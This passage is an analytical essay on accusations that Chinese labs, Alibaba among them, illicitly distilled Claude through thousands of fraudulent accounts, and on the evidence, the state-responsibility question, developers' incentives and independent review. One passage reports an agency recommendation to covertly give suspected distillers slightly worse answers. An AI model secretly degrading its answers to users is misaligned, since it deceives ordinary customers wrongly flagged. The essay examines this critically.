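Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba grew over the summer. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had exchanged more than 28.8 million messages with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Freifeld (2026) reported the letter for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In September Anthropic reported over 151 million exchanges between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

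The two counts of exchanges are compatible, since they cover different periods. The first averages about 640,000 a day. If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the later total must have come in the 56 days after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its daily use of Claude, or Anthropic later found older traffic that it had missed. The account numbers are harder to reconcile, and Anthropic does not explain why its figure fell from almost 25,000 to 3,500. In June it may have counted every account, and in September only those active at the peak.

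Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns to specific laboratories with high confidence, but it does not make the same claim about the Chinese state.

### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The agencies said that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which means only that officials probably knew. SecureWorld notes that the advisory presents no direct evidence of state direction or coordination.

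A government may know that companies are breaking a foreign firm's terms of use without having ordered them to. It may do nothing because it approves, doesn't care or has other priorities. The number of requests doesn't help distinguish between these possibilities. Whether Alibaba sent Claude 28 million messages or 151 million, the figure would be about as likely if officials had ordered the campaign as if they had only heard of it.

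On the published evidence, the case against China meets neither condition in Article 2, and the agencies didn't claim that it did. The six companies are not obviously state organs, and being aware of their conduct is not the same as instructing, directing or controlling it. It is also unclear which international obligation China would have breached, since the companies are accused of violating private contracts.

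Some news reports made the accusation stronger. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* names China in the headline and says that, according to the agencies, Chinese leaders "tacitly encouraged" the practice without directing it. Encouraging the practice goes further than being aware of it, but the phrase is CyberScoop's paraphrase, so the agencies' own wording is a safer guide to what they were willing to claim.

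The agencies also recommended that developers give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. A company can do this on much weaker evidence than a government needs to accuse a state, but The Next Web points out that each false positive would be an ordinary customer with no way of knowing. These customers would have no reason to complain, so the developer might never discover that it had wrongly attributed their requests to distillers.

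### The Chinese replies

The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The companies AP contacted did not immediately respond.

China's Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller reply in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a normal, neutral technique that American companies also used on Chinese models. It accused Washington of tying the interests of certain companies to national security and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms.

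Neither ministry addressed the evidence. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that Mao did not respond to the allegations against any of the companies or dispute the account of how they had disguised their requests. The commerce ministry's denial is also in tension with its argument that the alleged conduct would be normal. Its comparison with American companies is weak too, because Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, whereas Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China.

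China's Ministry of Commerce had made a more specific argument on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), it said the accusers had ignored how soon the Chinese models came out after the American ones, implying that there was no time to copy them. But if MiniMax could switch to a new Claude model within a day, as Anthropic says, a short gap between releases does not rule out distillation.

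The ministry's legal objection is stronger. Distillation isn't obviously illegal, as The Next Web acknowledges, and American developers face lawsuits over their own use of other people's work as training data. The agencies' best answer is that the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to get around access controls. That complaint is about how the companies got the data, so it would not apply to a company that distilled a model it was allowed to use.

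### Official accusations over break-ins

A developer's records are less closely connected to an official accusation for AI-enabled intrusions than for distillation. The House committee that repeated Anthropic's claim about GTG-1002 does not speak for the US government.

With GTG-20006, the government's accusation came before Anthropic's findings. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) notes that the United States had already linked Midnight Blizzard to Russia's SVR. Anthropic's records therefore added detail about what the hackers did but were not the source of that link.

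When Ukraine's response team blamed APT28 for LAMEHUG, it published an analysis of the malware rather than a developer's session records. The American notices on ARTEX did not name an attacker.

A government that wanted to rely on a developer's records would have to trust what a private company had collected, selected and interpreted, or obtain the originals and check them. If it then published its conclusion without the records, outsiders would have to trust both the company and the government.

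### What developers gain and lose

Developers have a stake in what they report, particularly about distillation. When Anthropic accuses Alibaba, it is accusing a competitor. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, connects the dispute with Anthropic's stock market flotation and whether the company can defend its lead against Chinese rivals. If those rivals' cheap models owe their quality to copying Claude, Anthropic's position looks better to investors. Anthropic also doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, so it has few customers there to lose by making the accusation.

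Anthropic also has a policy interest. In its February post, it argued that distillation strengthened the case for chip export controls, which it already supported. The June letter to the senators, sent before a hearing on AI, backed government efforts to combat distillation. The agencies had a policy to promote too, since the advisory refers to two White House documents on AI and national security.

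Other incentives discourage disclosure. A company that reports thousands of fraudulent accounts also admits that they got past its controls, and the report may prompt restrictions on the company. On 12 June, two days after Anthropic's letter, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's most advanced models because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could deploy them. Anthropic disabled access to the models worldwide. Freifeld does not say that the letter led to the restrictions, but other developers may conclude that it is safer to keep quiet about foreign users.

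These interests are a reason to give more weight to claims that others can check and claims that the company had little to gain from making. Anthropic linked one propaganda campaign to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a close partner of the United States, which is some evidence that it doesn't report only on US adversaries. Bias in which accounts companies investigate is harder to detect than errors in the cases they publish. If developers looked hardest at Chinese accounts, the overall picture would be misleading even if every published case were correct.

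### Would an independent body help?

One possible remedy is an organisation that neither the accusers nor the accused control. Microsoft called for such a body in 2017, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and others have made similar proposals. In 2021, the UN's experts recommended only that future UN work consider how to encourage common understandings and exchanges of practice on attribution.

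AI makes the idea more attractive because reviewers could read session records in confidence, including those a developer has good reason not to release, and publish a judgement. For GTG-1002, they could confirm the operators' working hours and compare the servers with those of known Chinese groups. They could also check how Anthropic had counted Alibaba's accounts.

But the body would depend for evidence on the developers and intelligence agencies whose work it was meant to check. A developer could decide which cases to submit and which records to include, unless a law required it to hand over everything. Intelligence agencies would be even less willing to share intercepted messages or the names of informants, which are often the evidence that connects a group to a state. The reviewers might confirm that two students in Hunan had used Claude to find software flaws without learning whether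 anyone had hired them.

Choosing members would also be difficult. If governments appointed the reviewers, Russia and China would want seats and could obstruct findings against themselves. If American companies funded and staffed the body, Beijing could dismiss its conclusions as it dismissed the advisory. A careful review also takes time, and a victim may need the attackers' server addresses within hours.

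A narrower arrangement would be easier to set up. Independent reviewers could check only the technical claims, such as whether two sets of accounts belong together or whether a company's count is right, and leave state responsibility to governments. They would also need to publish any disagreements with the developer, because outsiders have little reason to trust a reviewer who only ever confirms accusations. China could still reject the conclusion, but would find it harder to claim that nobody outside the accusing company had seen the evidence.
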